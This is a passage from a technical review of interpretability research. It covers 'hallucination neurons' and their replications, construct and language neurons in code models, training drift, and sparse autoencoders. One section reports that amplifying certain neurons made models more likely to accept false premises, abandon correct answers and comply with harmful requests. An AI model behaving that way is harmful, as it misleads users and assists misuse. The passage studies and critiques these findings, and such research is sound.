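The high scores on invented entities may also be less impressive than they look. When a question is about a medicine that doesn't exist, the only good response is to point that out, so the probe may only have to distinguish a refusal from a name. That would help explain how random neurons in Mistral 7B reached 80.9%.

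The training data has a similar problem, because the right and wrong answers come from different questions. The questions a model gets wrong ten times out of ten are presumably about more obscure people and events. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names, or to the model's uncertainty, would therefore predict wrong answers well. It could still be a useful warning sign, but it would be wrong to say that it responds to hallucination.

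Gao and colleagues also applied the probes, without retraining, to the base versions of the six models, which had not been instruction-tuned. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes did clearly better than guessing in every base model, and on TriviaQA the two Mistral models scored above 0.86. Instruction tuning also changed the weights of H-Neurons less than those of most other neurons. This is good evidence that pretraining mostly determines what these neurons respond to.

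### From hallucination to over-compliance

To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors between 0 and 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise in a question, followed misleading information in the prompt, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request. All four rates generally rose with the factor, though in some cases they fell over part of the range. For each unit increase in the factor, the rates rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones.

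They concluded that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is false or unsafe. On this view, a made-up answer is one form of over-compliance, because the model gives an answer when it should respond "I don't know."

This is an interesting idea, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Gao and colleagues don't describe a control in which they scaled random neurons, so some of the change may come from disturbing the model rather than from scaling these particular neurons. The test with misleading information is also a strange measure of *over*-compliance. Its prompts contain a false statement and ask for an answer based on it, so a model that uses the statement is following instructions, and the compliance rate is the model's accuracy on the benchmark. None of the four tests measures how often the model makes up answers to ordinary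 factual questions, which is what the probe learned to predict.

The training data don't separate compliance from refusal either. Gao and colleagues kept only questions that the model always answered, rightly or wrongly, so it was equally willing to answer in both groups. Supporting the new label would require showing that H-Neurons activate strongly when a model gives in to a mistaken user, for example, and not just that scaling them makes this more common.

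The "hallucination" label is therefore based on what the neurons predict, while "over-compliance" is based on what happens when someone scales them. If "over-compliance" is the right label, the neurons should also be active in many responses that contain no made-up facts, so they would have low precision as hallucination detectors outside question answering. So far, the detection results only justify calling them "neurons that predict wrong answers to factual questions."

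### A replication on two Gemma models

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues at Trakya University and Great Ormond Street Hospital published a replication, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They trained separate probes on TriviaQA, BioASQ and Natural Questions, and each probe selected two to nine of the 348,160 neurons. In Gemma, the probes' AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on Natural Questions. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower, and the datasets ranked in the same order.

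Gao and colleagues originally excluded refusals from the wrong answers, but Cavus and colleagues counted them as wrong. These scores may therefore partly reflect how well the probes detect the model declining to answer rather than hallucinating.

Cavus and colleagues report better detection results than the original on TriviaQA and BioASQ. But they compare how far their AUROC is from 0.5 with the original's advantage in *accuracy* over random neurons, and these are different quantities. A fairer comparison uses probes trained on TriviaQA in Gemma 3 4B and gives right and wrong answers equal weight. By this measure, detection replicates at about the same level, with accuracy of 71% on TriviaQA (77% in the original), 78% on BioASQ (71%) and 65% on Natural Questions (71%).

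The probe trained on TriviaQA transferred well to BioASQ, with an AUROC of 0.87, but the AUROC of the probe trained on BioASQ fell from 0.97 on BioASQ to 0.63 on TriviaQA.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested a wider range of subjects, including law, science, finance, moral judgement and code, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Probes averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on, but only 0.563 in a different domain. They transferred best between law and science, with an AUROC of around 0.7 in both directions.

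Many of the "hallucinations" in this study are wrong answers to classification questions, such as whether a piece of code has a security flaw or whether a sentence of financial news is positive. If most of a model's mistakes on such a task come from giving one label too often, a probe can predict them by recognizing that label. This might explain why some probes did much worse than guessing when tested on another domain. One probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements, so it usually scored right answers higher than wrong ones.

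So the detection claim still stands for short factual questions like those in TriviaQA. The evidence is against a general signal that a model is wrong, but Vaddi and Vaddi's results provide little evidence on whether there is a general signal that it is making something up.

### Five diagnostics

Detection was not the main concern of Cavus and colleagues. They wanted to know whether an L1 probe finds *the* neurons that hold the information or just a convenient selection of them, and they proposed five checks for any study that uses this method:

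1. Correlation: for each selected neuron, look for an unselected one whose values correlate with it at more than 0.7 in either direction. It is a warning sign if more than about 30% of the selected neurons have one.
2. Stability: resample the training data at random, repeat the selection at least five times, and compare the resulting sets. The measure is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, and an average below 0.7 is a warning sign.
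3. Agreement between penalties: train the probe again with an L2 penalty, take the same number of top neurons, and see how many of the L1 selection are among them. Less than half is a warning sign.
4. Intervention: compare the effect of changing the selected neurons with that of changing random neurons from the same layers.
5. Overlap: repeat the selection on other datasets and models, and check whether the same neurons appear.

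The table gives the results of the first three for Gemma 3 4B. The TriviaQA row comes from a second run, in which the probe selected ten neurons rather than nine.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a correlated partner | Average overlap between resamples | Also selected under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Natural Questions | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

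Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlated partner outside the set. Not all of these partners are close substitutes, since at a correlation of 0.7 one neuron accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. The highest correlation, however, was 0.973. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have such a partner. If most do, the result is a general property of the model, not specific to H-Neurons. Either way, the probe's choice between near copies is partly arbitrary.

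The overlaps between resamples are low by the 0.7 cut-off of Cavus and colleagues, who describe all their thresholds as rules of thumb, but they are far above chance. An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten means they share about six neurons, whereas two random sets of ten from 348,160 would almost never share even one. Vaddi and Vaddi found a similar average, 0.467, when they retrained their probes with different random seeds. Repeated runs therefore select some of the same neurons, but a good part of the list will probably change from one run to the next.

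L1 and L2 can be expected to disagree when neurons are correlated, so the third check mostly confirms the first.

TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four of the neurons that the probes selected, TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared one, and BioASQ and Natural Questions shared none. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 is the best candidate for a more general role, because the probes selected it for TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and for BioASQ in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues did not intervene on this neuron alone.

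Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested localization more directly by using larger sets of random neurons. They trained probes on medical questions in four models, using neurons from a single layer at the point where the answer begins. Selected neurons did better than random ones in sets of fewer than about 50, but the difference disappeared by about 300. In every model, a probe on 500 random neurons had an AUROC within 0.007 of the best probe's. The original comparison could not have revealed this because its random sets were always the same size as the very small sets of H-Neurons.

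The probe's overall score for Meditron, a medical model based on Llama 2, may largely reflect which dataset each question came from. Meditron's share of wrong answers ranged from 5% on one dataset to 74% on another. Based on the reported counts, a probe that recognized only the dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.77 on all the questions together, and the actual probe had 0.80. Within the two exam datasets, Meditron's probes scored only about 0.6. Random neurons may do so well for Meditron because almost any few hundred neurons reveal the format of the question. The result is more convincing for Llama 3.1 8B, whose probes scored between 0.79 and 0.97 within each dataset.

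The localization claim therefore fails. An L1 probe picks useful neurons from a larger correlated group, and others in the group would work about as well.

### Suppressing the neurons

Cavus and colleagues also tested the causal claim by setting the selected neurons to zero or doubling them on 500 questions, with five random seeds. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model and dataset | Unmodified model | H-Neurons set to zero | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons changed |
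|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

The paper's results don't support its conclusion that suppressing H-Neurons has a statistically significant effect that suppressing random neurons doesn't reproduce. McNemar's test compares the suppressed model with the unmodified one (p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma), so it shows only that suppression changed accuracy. In Gemma, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with H-Neurons set to zero and by 1.4 points with random neurons set to zero. The paper reports no test of this one-point difference, which amounts to five questions in 500. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, while suppressing H-Neurons changed it by only 0.9.

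The direction of the effect is also a problem. If these neurons cause hallucinations, setting them to zero should reduce wrong answers, but accuracy fell. The model may have declined to answer more often, since refusals count as wrong. That would fit the over-compliance theory, and counting wrong answers and refusals separately would test whether it happened. But doubling the neurons' values also lowered accuracy, so the simplest explanation is that any interference makes the model slightly worse. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the model's general abilities had suffered.

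Two of the other studies also compared selected neurons with random ones, and neither found a clear difference. When Vankadaru and colleagues steered each set, the output moved by an average of 0.012 for selected neurons and 0.008 for random ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to about 0.01. Stronger steering didn't reliably change how often the model was right. Some of their datasets had too few wrong answers for a good test, but the larger ones showed no advantage for selected neurons either. Vaddi and Vaddi set H-Neurons to zero in three models, which changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, well within chance (p = 0.316). That result alone doesn't rule out a causal role, given what Antverg and Belinkov found about zeroing, but Vankadaru and colleagues also tried shifting activations along the average difference between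 right and wrong answers, without success.

The best evidence for a causal effect comes from a study of made-up references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 32B to list papers from memory and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier) of each. They then used CETT to look for separate neurons for each field, with a more careful selection procedure. They trained an elastic net on 20 random halves of the data and kept only the neurons it selected more than 60% of the time. This left 30 to 224 neurons with positive weights per field, and no neuron met this threshold when they shuffled the labels. This largely answers the objection about stability, though other neurons may still be able to substitute for the selected ones.

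Setting the title neurons to zero raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and setting the author neurons to zero raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Setting random neurons to zero lowered these shares to 59.9% and 15.3%. But the same intervention made venues and years less accurate and hardly affected DOIs. Each condition had only about 100 references, so the gains for titles and author lists amount to six or seven references each. Across the five fields, the advantage over random neurons was not quite significant (p = 0.062), but five fields are too few for a sensitive test.

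Silencing random neurons lowered the share of correct titles by 16 points, which is puzzling because it affected at most a few hundred of 1.8 million neurons. A small change early in a list can lead the model to name entirely different papers, so these percentages may vary a lot whichever neurons one changes. Chen and colleagues also multiplied the title neurons by four, which cut correct titles to 4.7%, correct DOIs to 2.4% and correct authors to zero. This looks more like general damage than an effect on titles, and they did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

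These studies therefore neither prove nor refute the causal claim. Small sets of neurons may well contribute to particular kinds of made-up answers, such as false titles. But none of the studies shows that changing H-Neurons affects a model's factual errors more than changing random neurons does, and the experiments on over-compliance lack the control needed to answer the same question about that behavior.

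## Programming constructs in the neurons of code models

In the hallucination studies, a neuron could separate right from wrong answers by responding to some other difference between the questions. Such differences are easier to control in code, because a parser can determine exactly whether a program contains a `for` loop, and software can generate thousands of programs that differ only in chosen ways. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) uses this control to measure how strongly each neuron in a code model responds to a construct, either an element of Python's grammar, such as the `for` loop, or a built-in name, such as `len`.

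### Three sets of prompts

For the `for` loop, set A contains loops such as `for x in range(n):` with a body. Set B contains the word `for` in other roles, such as in a comment, a string or a comprehension (a compact expression that builds a list). Set C is ordinary code that isn't built around any construct. A generator samples the variable names, nesting, length and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files.

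Wilam records each neuron's activation at the word `for` and computes

(mean on A − mean on B) / spread on C

where the spread is the standard deviation. Subtracting B removes the neuron's response to the word itself, and dividing by the spread makes neurons with large and small activations comparable. The table works this out for three invented neurons.

| Neuron | Mean on A | Mean on B | Mean on C | Spread on C | (A − C) / spread | A − B | (A − B) / spread |
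|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| G | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Comparing loops only with ordinary code would rank G first, although G responds to the word `for` wherever it appears. The difference between A and B would rank H first, although a difference of 2.0 is small compared with how much H normally varies. Wilam's formula ranks F first, with a response to loops two ordinary standard deviations above its response to the word alone.

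A neuron's usual activation also varies with position in the code, so Wilam calculates the spread separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the token's type and which fifth of the prompt it is in. The results for all 147,456 neurons make up the construct's profile, and the 5% with the highest values (7,373 neurons) are its carriers. Every construct has the same number of carriers by definition, so these are not concept neurons in the sense of one neuron per concept.

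The idea behind set B appeared earlier in *CSP-Atlas* (2026), where Wilam used prompts that contain a keyword without its usual syntax. This is a good control, but the model processes code from left to right, so its activations at `for` can't depend on the rest of the loop. The keyword usually appears at the start of a line in set A and inside a comment, string or expression in set B. A neuron that responds to any keyword at the start of a line could therefore count as a carrier of the `for` loop. Such neurons probably don't dominate, because when Wilam grouped constructs by shared carriers, the groups did not separate statements from expressions.

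### The noise unit and the nine checks

Each construct has eight basic shapes, or cores. One core for the `for` loop, for example, loops over a `range` and counts something. Wilam puts each core in 90 different surroundings, which gives 720 prompts per set, and then draws the surroundings again to get a second batch. The distance between two profiles is

d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the profiles have the same shape. The distance between the profiles from the two batches is the noise unit. The median cosine between batches is 0.986, which gives a noise unit of 0.17. If the same construct's profile at another point in training had a cosine of 0.90 with the first, it would be 0.45 away, or about 2.7 noise units.

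Both batches use the same eight cores, so the unit doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of cores. Wilam resamples the cores to compute confidence intervals, much as Cavus and colleagues resampled training data to test their hallucination neurons.

Nine checks then test the prompts on the model. The table gives the results at the end of OpenCoder-1.5B's main training.

| Check | Question | Result |
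|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Do the two batches give the same profile? | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| Convergence | How many prompts are enough? | 56 of the 720, for a typical construct |
| Length | Does lengthening the prompt matter? | Little for most constructs, but it affects 49% of neurons for `for` |
| Mixture | Does changing the mix of surroundings matter? | It moves the profile by a median of 2.3 noise units |
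| Calibration | Are the intervals wide enough? | Too narrow for 33 of 188 constructs |
| Companions | Do A and B contain the same neighbouring constructs? | No, for all eight constructs tested |
| Shuffled labels (must pass) | Does a profile remain if A and B are mixed up? | The real profile is at least 7.2 times as large |
| Split halves (must pass) | Do two halves of the same set differ as much? | The real profile is at least 6.0 times as large |
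| Minimum spread | Does the lower limit on the spread matter? | Hardly |

Only the shuffled-label and split-half checks can block a reading. The first is related to the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues. Wilam ran both checks on 31 constructs, and all 31 passed. The checks rule out a profile produced by chance, but any systematic difference between A and B would also pass, even one unrelated to the construct's role.

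The companion check found such differences. When Wilam reweighted set B to match set A's companions for Python's `with` statement, the new carriers overlapped the old ones by only 77%, compared with the 92% to 94% expected between two batches. For `for`, the same correction did not clearly change which neurons were carriers. The mixture result means that even with all three sets, the reading depends on how often each kind of surrounding code appears.

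### Results on OpenCoder-1.5B

OpenCoder-1.5B is a code model with 1.5 billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Wilam built prompts for 188 constructs. Nineteen failed a separate requirement that the measured position contain the same token in at least 80% of prompts. The excluded constructs include function definitions, function calls, assignments and lists, which are among the most common in Python. Of the 169 constructs left, 143 are built-in names, 69 of them exception classes, so totals over all 169 reflect names more than grammar.

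The profiles are only moderately concentrated. For the `for` loop, the top 5% of neurons accounted for 51% of the profile's squared size at the end of training, compared with 39% in an untrained network of the same design with random weights. The two networks differed more in repeatability. The carriers from the two batches overlapped by 84% in the trained network and 28% in the untrained one, compared with the 5% expected for random sets.

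Which neurons are carriers depends on both the word and its role. The carriers for the `for` loop overlapped by about a quarter with the carriers for `for` in a comprehension. Even among `for` loops, the overlap was only 49% between indented and unindented loops, where the model uses different tokens for the same word.

To test causation, Wilam used 16 constructs whose grammar constrains what comes next, such as the colon after `for x in y`. Setting the carriers to zero raised the loss (the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability) by a median of 0.40 more than setting random neurons to zero. This difference is equivalent to cutting the correct token's probability by about a third. For eight of the 16 constructs, zeroing the carriers had a larger effect than zeroing any of 320 random sets.

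This is good evidence that the model uses the carriers as a group, but not that it uses them specifically for that construct. Carriers tend to belong to many constructs' sets, and the random sets aren't matched for this. Removing another construct's carriers would be a better control.

### Carriers keep changing during training

In *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), Wilam followed the 169 constructs through 35 checkpoints, from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training. The term comes from neuroscience, where it means that the neurons carrying a piece of information change while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Wilam had predicted in writing that most constructs would settle into a stable set of neurons, but none did.

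By 84 billion tokens, 4% of the way through training, the model had mostly stopped improving at the positions where grammar constrains the next token. The set of carriers kept changing, though more slowly. Late in training, about 46% of a construct's carriers dropped out over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, roughly 5% of the run. Noise between batches would account for only 16%. By the end, only 14% of the carriers from 84 billion tokens were still carriers, and removing that earlier set was not clearly more harmful than removing random neurons.

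The turnover isn't completely random. Of the neurons that left a construct's set, 57% returned at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% of matched neurons that were also outside the set. According to Wilam, the best explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training keeps moving between them, though the data don't prove this.

Wilam changed the rule for detecting stability after looking at the data, because the original rule made twelve constructs appear to settle at the same checkpoint. The change seems justified, since the original rule compared checkpoints that were closer together near the end of training, which made the carriers look more stable. When artificial stability was added to the data, the new rule detected sudden settling in 99% of cases but could not detect gradual settling that began at 1 trillion tokens or later. The turnover figures don't depend on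 either rule.

Wilam cites *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026), which found similar instability in the neurons that matter most for facts in OLMo 7B. By contrast, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reported that over 80% of the neurons it studied persisted between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps. However, those neurons behave alike in five separately trained models, so they may be unusually stable.

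Researchers can still study a finished model's neurons despite drift, because its weights are fixed. But a list of neurons made at one checkpoint may not hold at another. It is unclear how far this applies to the usual last phase of training, when the learning rate falls. Turnover slowed for every construct in that phase, but the training data also changed.

All these results come from one training run of one model. The prompts are short, with a median of 55 tokens, and Wilam did not test longer contexts, attention or the residual stream. Wilam also did not compare the generated prompts with real code. The generated programs are grammatical but meaningless, with lines such as `for newpath in closing_brace_pos_store.closing_brace_pos:`, whereas in real code the names and the program's purpose also help predict what comes next.

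### Neurons for whole programming languages

Earlier studies did use real programs, but to look for neurons specific to a language such as Python or Java. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, ran up to 50,000 GitHub files in each of 11 languages, plus Wikipedia articles, through CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, they measured how often its activation was above zero in each language, scaled these rates to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy

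−Σ p · log p

where p is a language's scaled rate. Entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the activity. With three languages, a neuron that is active on 60% of Python tokens and 5% of tokens in each of the others has an entropy of 0.51, while one that is equally active in all three has 1.10.

Most of the selected neurons were in the bottom layers, with a smaller cluster about two-thirds of the way up. Those selected for only one programming language were mainly in the top three layers, where the model prepares its output. In Llama 3.1, switching off a language's neurons usually reduced the model's accuracy in predicting that language more than in predicting others. This did not work well for Java and C#, whose internal representations resemble those of several other languages. In CodeLlama, the effects were small for every language.

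Real files differ in much more than grammar. A neuron that is active mostly on Python might be responding to indentation or to the names of popular Python libraries, and there is no equivalent of set B to rule this out.

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found that the entropy method chose poor targets. Switching off its "Java" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B slightly improved the model's Java, and switching off its "Python" neurons hurt JavaScript more than Python. They instead scored each neuron by the size of its activation multiplied by the size of the loss gradient, averaged over programs in a language. To count as specific, a neuron had to score at least 1.5 times as high for one language as for any other. (They also counted units in attention as neurons.)

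The table gives the percentage of programming problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved in up to three attempts with each group of neurons set to zero.

| Neurons set to zero | Number of neurons | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| C++ | 2,290 | 6.7 | 31.7 | 48.2 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| Java | 1,008 | 43.3 | 27.4 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 45.7 |
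| Python | 4,656 | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.1 |
| Go | 315 | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |

Removing 315 Go neurons nearly eliminated the model's ability to write Go and had little effect on the other languages except C++. Removing 315 random neurons left its Go score at 32.9%. The Python neurons are much less specific, since removing them hurt JavaScript about as much as Python. In the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing the Python neurons barely affected JavaScript, so this overlap varies between models.

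Yin and colleagues also isolated Java more successfully than Kargaran and colleagues. A better score may be part of the reason, but the five languages Yin and colleagues studied did not include C#, which closely resembles Java. A neuron that responds to both languages would look specific to Java in their study but shared in Kargaran and colleagues' study.

### Shared concepts and their uses

Both studies found the clearest signs of shared concepts outside the bottom and top layers, though in the representations of whole layers rather than single neurons. Kargaran and colleagues converted intermediate vectors into tokens while the models translated code. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, the intermediate layers produced words such as "range" and "until", which are not keywords in Java or Rust. Yin and colleagues found that programs that do the same thing in different languages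 had similar representations in layers 8 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which they call concept layers. A linear probe was also worst at recovering grammatical details around these layers.

More recent evidence suggests that the sharing is incomplete. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026), researchers transferred internal states between programming tasks to change how a model solved a problem. How well this worked depended heavily on the two languages. In one example, a state from a Haskell task led Gemma 4 31B to write a recursive Java function, whereas asking in words for iteration produced a loop.

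Yin and colleagues applied their findings to three tasks. The most convincing result is for detecting pairs of programs that do the same thing. Comparing representations from layer 9 of Llama 3.1 8B gave an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for asking the model directly. Layers outside the middle did worse, which supports the idea of concept layers. Asking directly is a weak baseline, though, because this version of the model had not been trained to follow instructions.

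For fine-tuning, they updated only the parts of the network that contained a language's neurons, and compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains small added matrices. Their method did better than LoRA when the model was trained and tested on Python (46% of problems solved, compared with 42%), but worse when it was trained and tested on JavaScript (44%, compared with 52%). Performance on languages not used for training fell by an average of 2.6% with their method and 7.0% with LoRA. But their method usually trained far fewer weights, which could reduce forgetting regardless of which neurons it chose, and they did not compare it with updating randomly chosen parts of the same size.

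The third task was to summarize Ruby code after training on Python and Java summaries. Training only the concept layers and those above them scored 16.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text, while using the same training schedule on a broader set of layers scored 14.7. On PHP, training only the concept layers and those above them scored slightly lower than training the broader set (15.2 against 15.5), and both scored lower than training on PHP directly (17.3).

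## Sparse autoencoder features compared with a model's own neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents a trained model's activations using new units called SAE features. Researchers build SAEs because a model's own neurons often serve several concepts. In the code model, for example, one neuron could be a carrier for many Python constructs. An SAE usually has many more features than the activation vector has entries, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any one token. Researchers hope that each feature then responds to a single concept.

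### How an SAE turns two neurons into three features

To train an SAE, researchers run the model over a large collection of text without changing it, and save the activation vector x at one layer for every token. For *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the studies that made the method popular, they saved 5 to 50 million vectors, and a training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The SAE then learns to rebuild each vector from a few features:

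z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The first line is the encoder, which computes the features' activations z. The second is the decoder, which turns them back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector. Each feature has its own column of W₂, a direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|z|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, here on the features' activations rather than on a probe's weights.

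The invented neurons P and R from the first section had activations of (1, 0) for a complaint about price, (0, 1) for a complaint about delivery and (0.7, 0.7) for sarcasm. Suppose an SAE has learned three features from them:

- price = ReLU(P − R)
- delivery = ReLU(R − P)
- sarcasm = ReLU(2.5P + 2.5R − 2.5)

For each unit of activation, the decoder adds (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.7, 0.7) respectively.

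| Review | P, R | Price feature | Delivery feature | Sarcasm feature | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about price | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| Complains about delivery | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| Sarcastic | 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| Complains about both, not sarcastic | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.75, 1.75 |

The first three reconstructions are exact, and each kind of review activates one feature. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for the sarcastic review is 0.1. An SAE without a sarcasm feature would have to reconstruct that review as 0.7 of the price feature plus 0.7 of the delivery feature, for a penalty of 0.14, so a separate sarcasm feature lowers the penalty.

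The penalty also slightly lowers the activations. For the price complaint, lowering the feature from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training settles on the lower value. Many newer SAEs avoid this by using Top-K, which drops the penalty and keeps only the K highest activations.

The last row shows the same mistake that superposition caused earlier. A better encoder wouldn't fix it, because writing (1, 1) as 1.43 units of sarcasm incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than writing it as one unit each of price and delivery. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves when a single ReLU feature can separate a concept from everything else. The smallest convex shape around the concept's vectors must not meet the smallest convex shape around all the other vectors.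 Here the sarcasm vector, (0.7, 0.7), lies inside the triangle formed by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so no single feature can pick out sarcasm. Two features together can, for example if one activates when P + R is above 1.2 and the other when it is below 1.6.

The claim in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that SAEs "undo" polysemanticity is too strong. The features an SAE finds also depend on its settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. A Top-K SAE recovered 98.4% of them with K at 20 but only 23.4% with K at 50. Other common faults are splitting, where several features share one concept, and absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For instance, a feature for complaints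 might not activate on complaints about price because a price feature already covers them.

There is decent evidence that features are easier to describe than neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new version of a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first published in 2024, Claude 3 Opus described 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predicted their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. When the researchers read 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. However, according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, SAEs trained on transformers with random weights have had similar scores in several tests. Some of what makes a feature easy to describe may therefore come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

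### Twenty features for a text classifier

An SAE trained on general text has features for many concepts, such as Arabic script and scientific citations, but only a few matter for any one task. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) built ClassifSAE, an SAE that learns only the features a classifier needs. They tested it on seven models, from BERT to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, after adapting each model to four datasets: AG News, IMDB, and two collections of tweets, one labelled for sentiment and the other for offensive language.

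ClassifSAE trains on the task's texts, using one vector per text from near the end of the model. In Llama, this vector comes from the token just before the label and contains the information the model needs to predict that label. Le Bail and colleagues added two terms to the usual SAE loss. One trains a small classifier, alongside the SAE, to reproduce the model's label from a subset of the features, which pushes the relevant concepts into that subset. The other penalizes any feature that activates on more than 10% of the texts in a batch, because some features activated on a very large share of texts without this penalty.

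The table compares ClassifSAE with a plain Top-K SAE and three other ways of extracting concepts, each limited to 20 concepts. The results are averages over the seven models.

| Method | Labels preserved (%) | Labels changed by removing a concept (%) | Coherence | Texts activating a concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 98.2 | 3.1 | 0.02 | 100 |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8 | 3.4 | 0.28 | 32 |
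| HI-Concept | 99.2 | 21.0 | 0.12 | 51 |
| Plain SAE | 94.9 | 6.9 | 0.19 | 30 |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9 | 13.4 | 0.41 | 9 |

"Labels preserved" is how often the model gives the same label when the reconstruction replaces its own vector. The next column covers only texts on which the removed concept was active. Coherence is the similarity in meaning among the texts that activate a concept, measured with a separate model. An average pair of texts scores 0.

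ClassifSAE's concepts are the most coherent and have the second-largest effect on the label, behind HI-Concept, whose training directly rewards such effects. But the coherence scores aren't quite comparable, because 9% of the texts can resemble each other more easily than 51% can, and ClassifSAE's own penalty keeps its share that low. In the two largest models, removing one of its concepts changed the label about as often as removing one of the plain SAE's (11.3% against 11.6% in Mistral, and 17.6% against 16.0% in Llama), so the added classifier made little difference there.

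Coherence also resembles precision, and the study does not measure coverage because its texts have no labels for the concepts themselves. Le Bail and colleagues did not include the models' own neurons as a baseline either. Their results show that training an SAE for a task gives better features than training a plain one on the same texts, but they do not show that either SAE gives better features than 20 neurons picked from the model.

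Features like these can help people inspect a classifier. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a tool that lists the features of a news classifier, including one that activates on sports statistics. For each feature, the tool shows example texts and the topics the classifier predicted for them.

### Features as a source of hypotheses

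In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to find what predicts an outcome, such as which headlines people click on. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains a Top-K SAE on text embeddings, vectors that a separate OpenAI model produces for whole texts. An L1-penalized regression then selects 20 features that predict the outcome. GPT-4o writes several descriptions of each feature from texts with high and low activations, and the method keeps the most accurate one.

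The end product is the description. To test it, a smaller language model marks which new texts fit the description, and a regression checks whether those marks predict the outcome. A description can do worse than its feature, but Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without the feature (or the description). Then

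S(description) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − m)/q

where m is the lower of precision and coverage, and q is the share of texts that don't activate the feature or the share that don't fit the description, whichever is smaller. Suppose that headlines with a certain feature win a comparison of click rates 20 percentage points more often, and that m and q are both 0.95. The description must then be worth at least 0.20 − 0.05/0.95, or about 15 points. If m is only 0.75, the formula subtracts 26 points and guarantees nothing. Descriptions as loose as those for GPT-2 XL's neurons would therefore get no help from this theorem.

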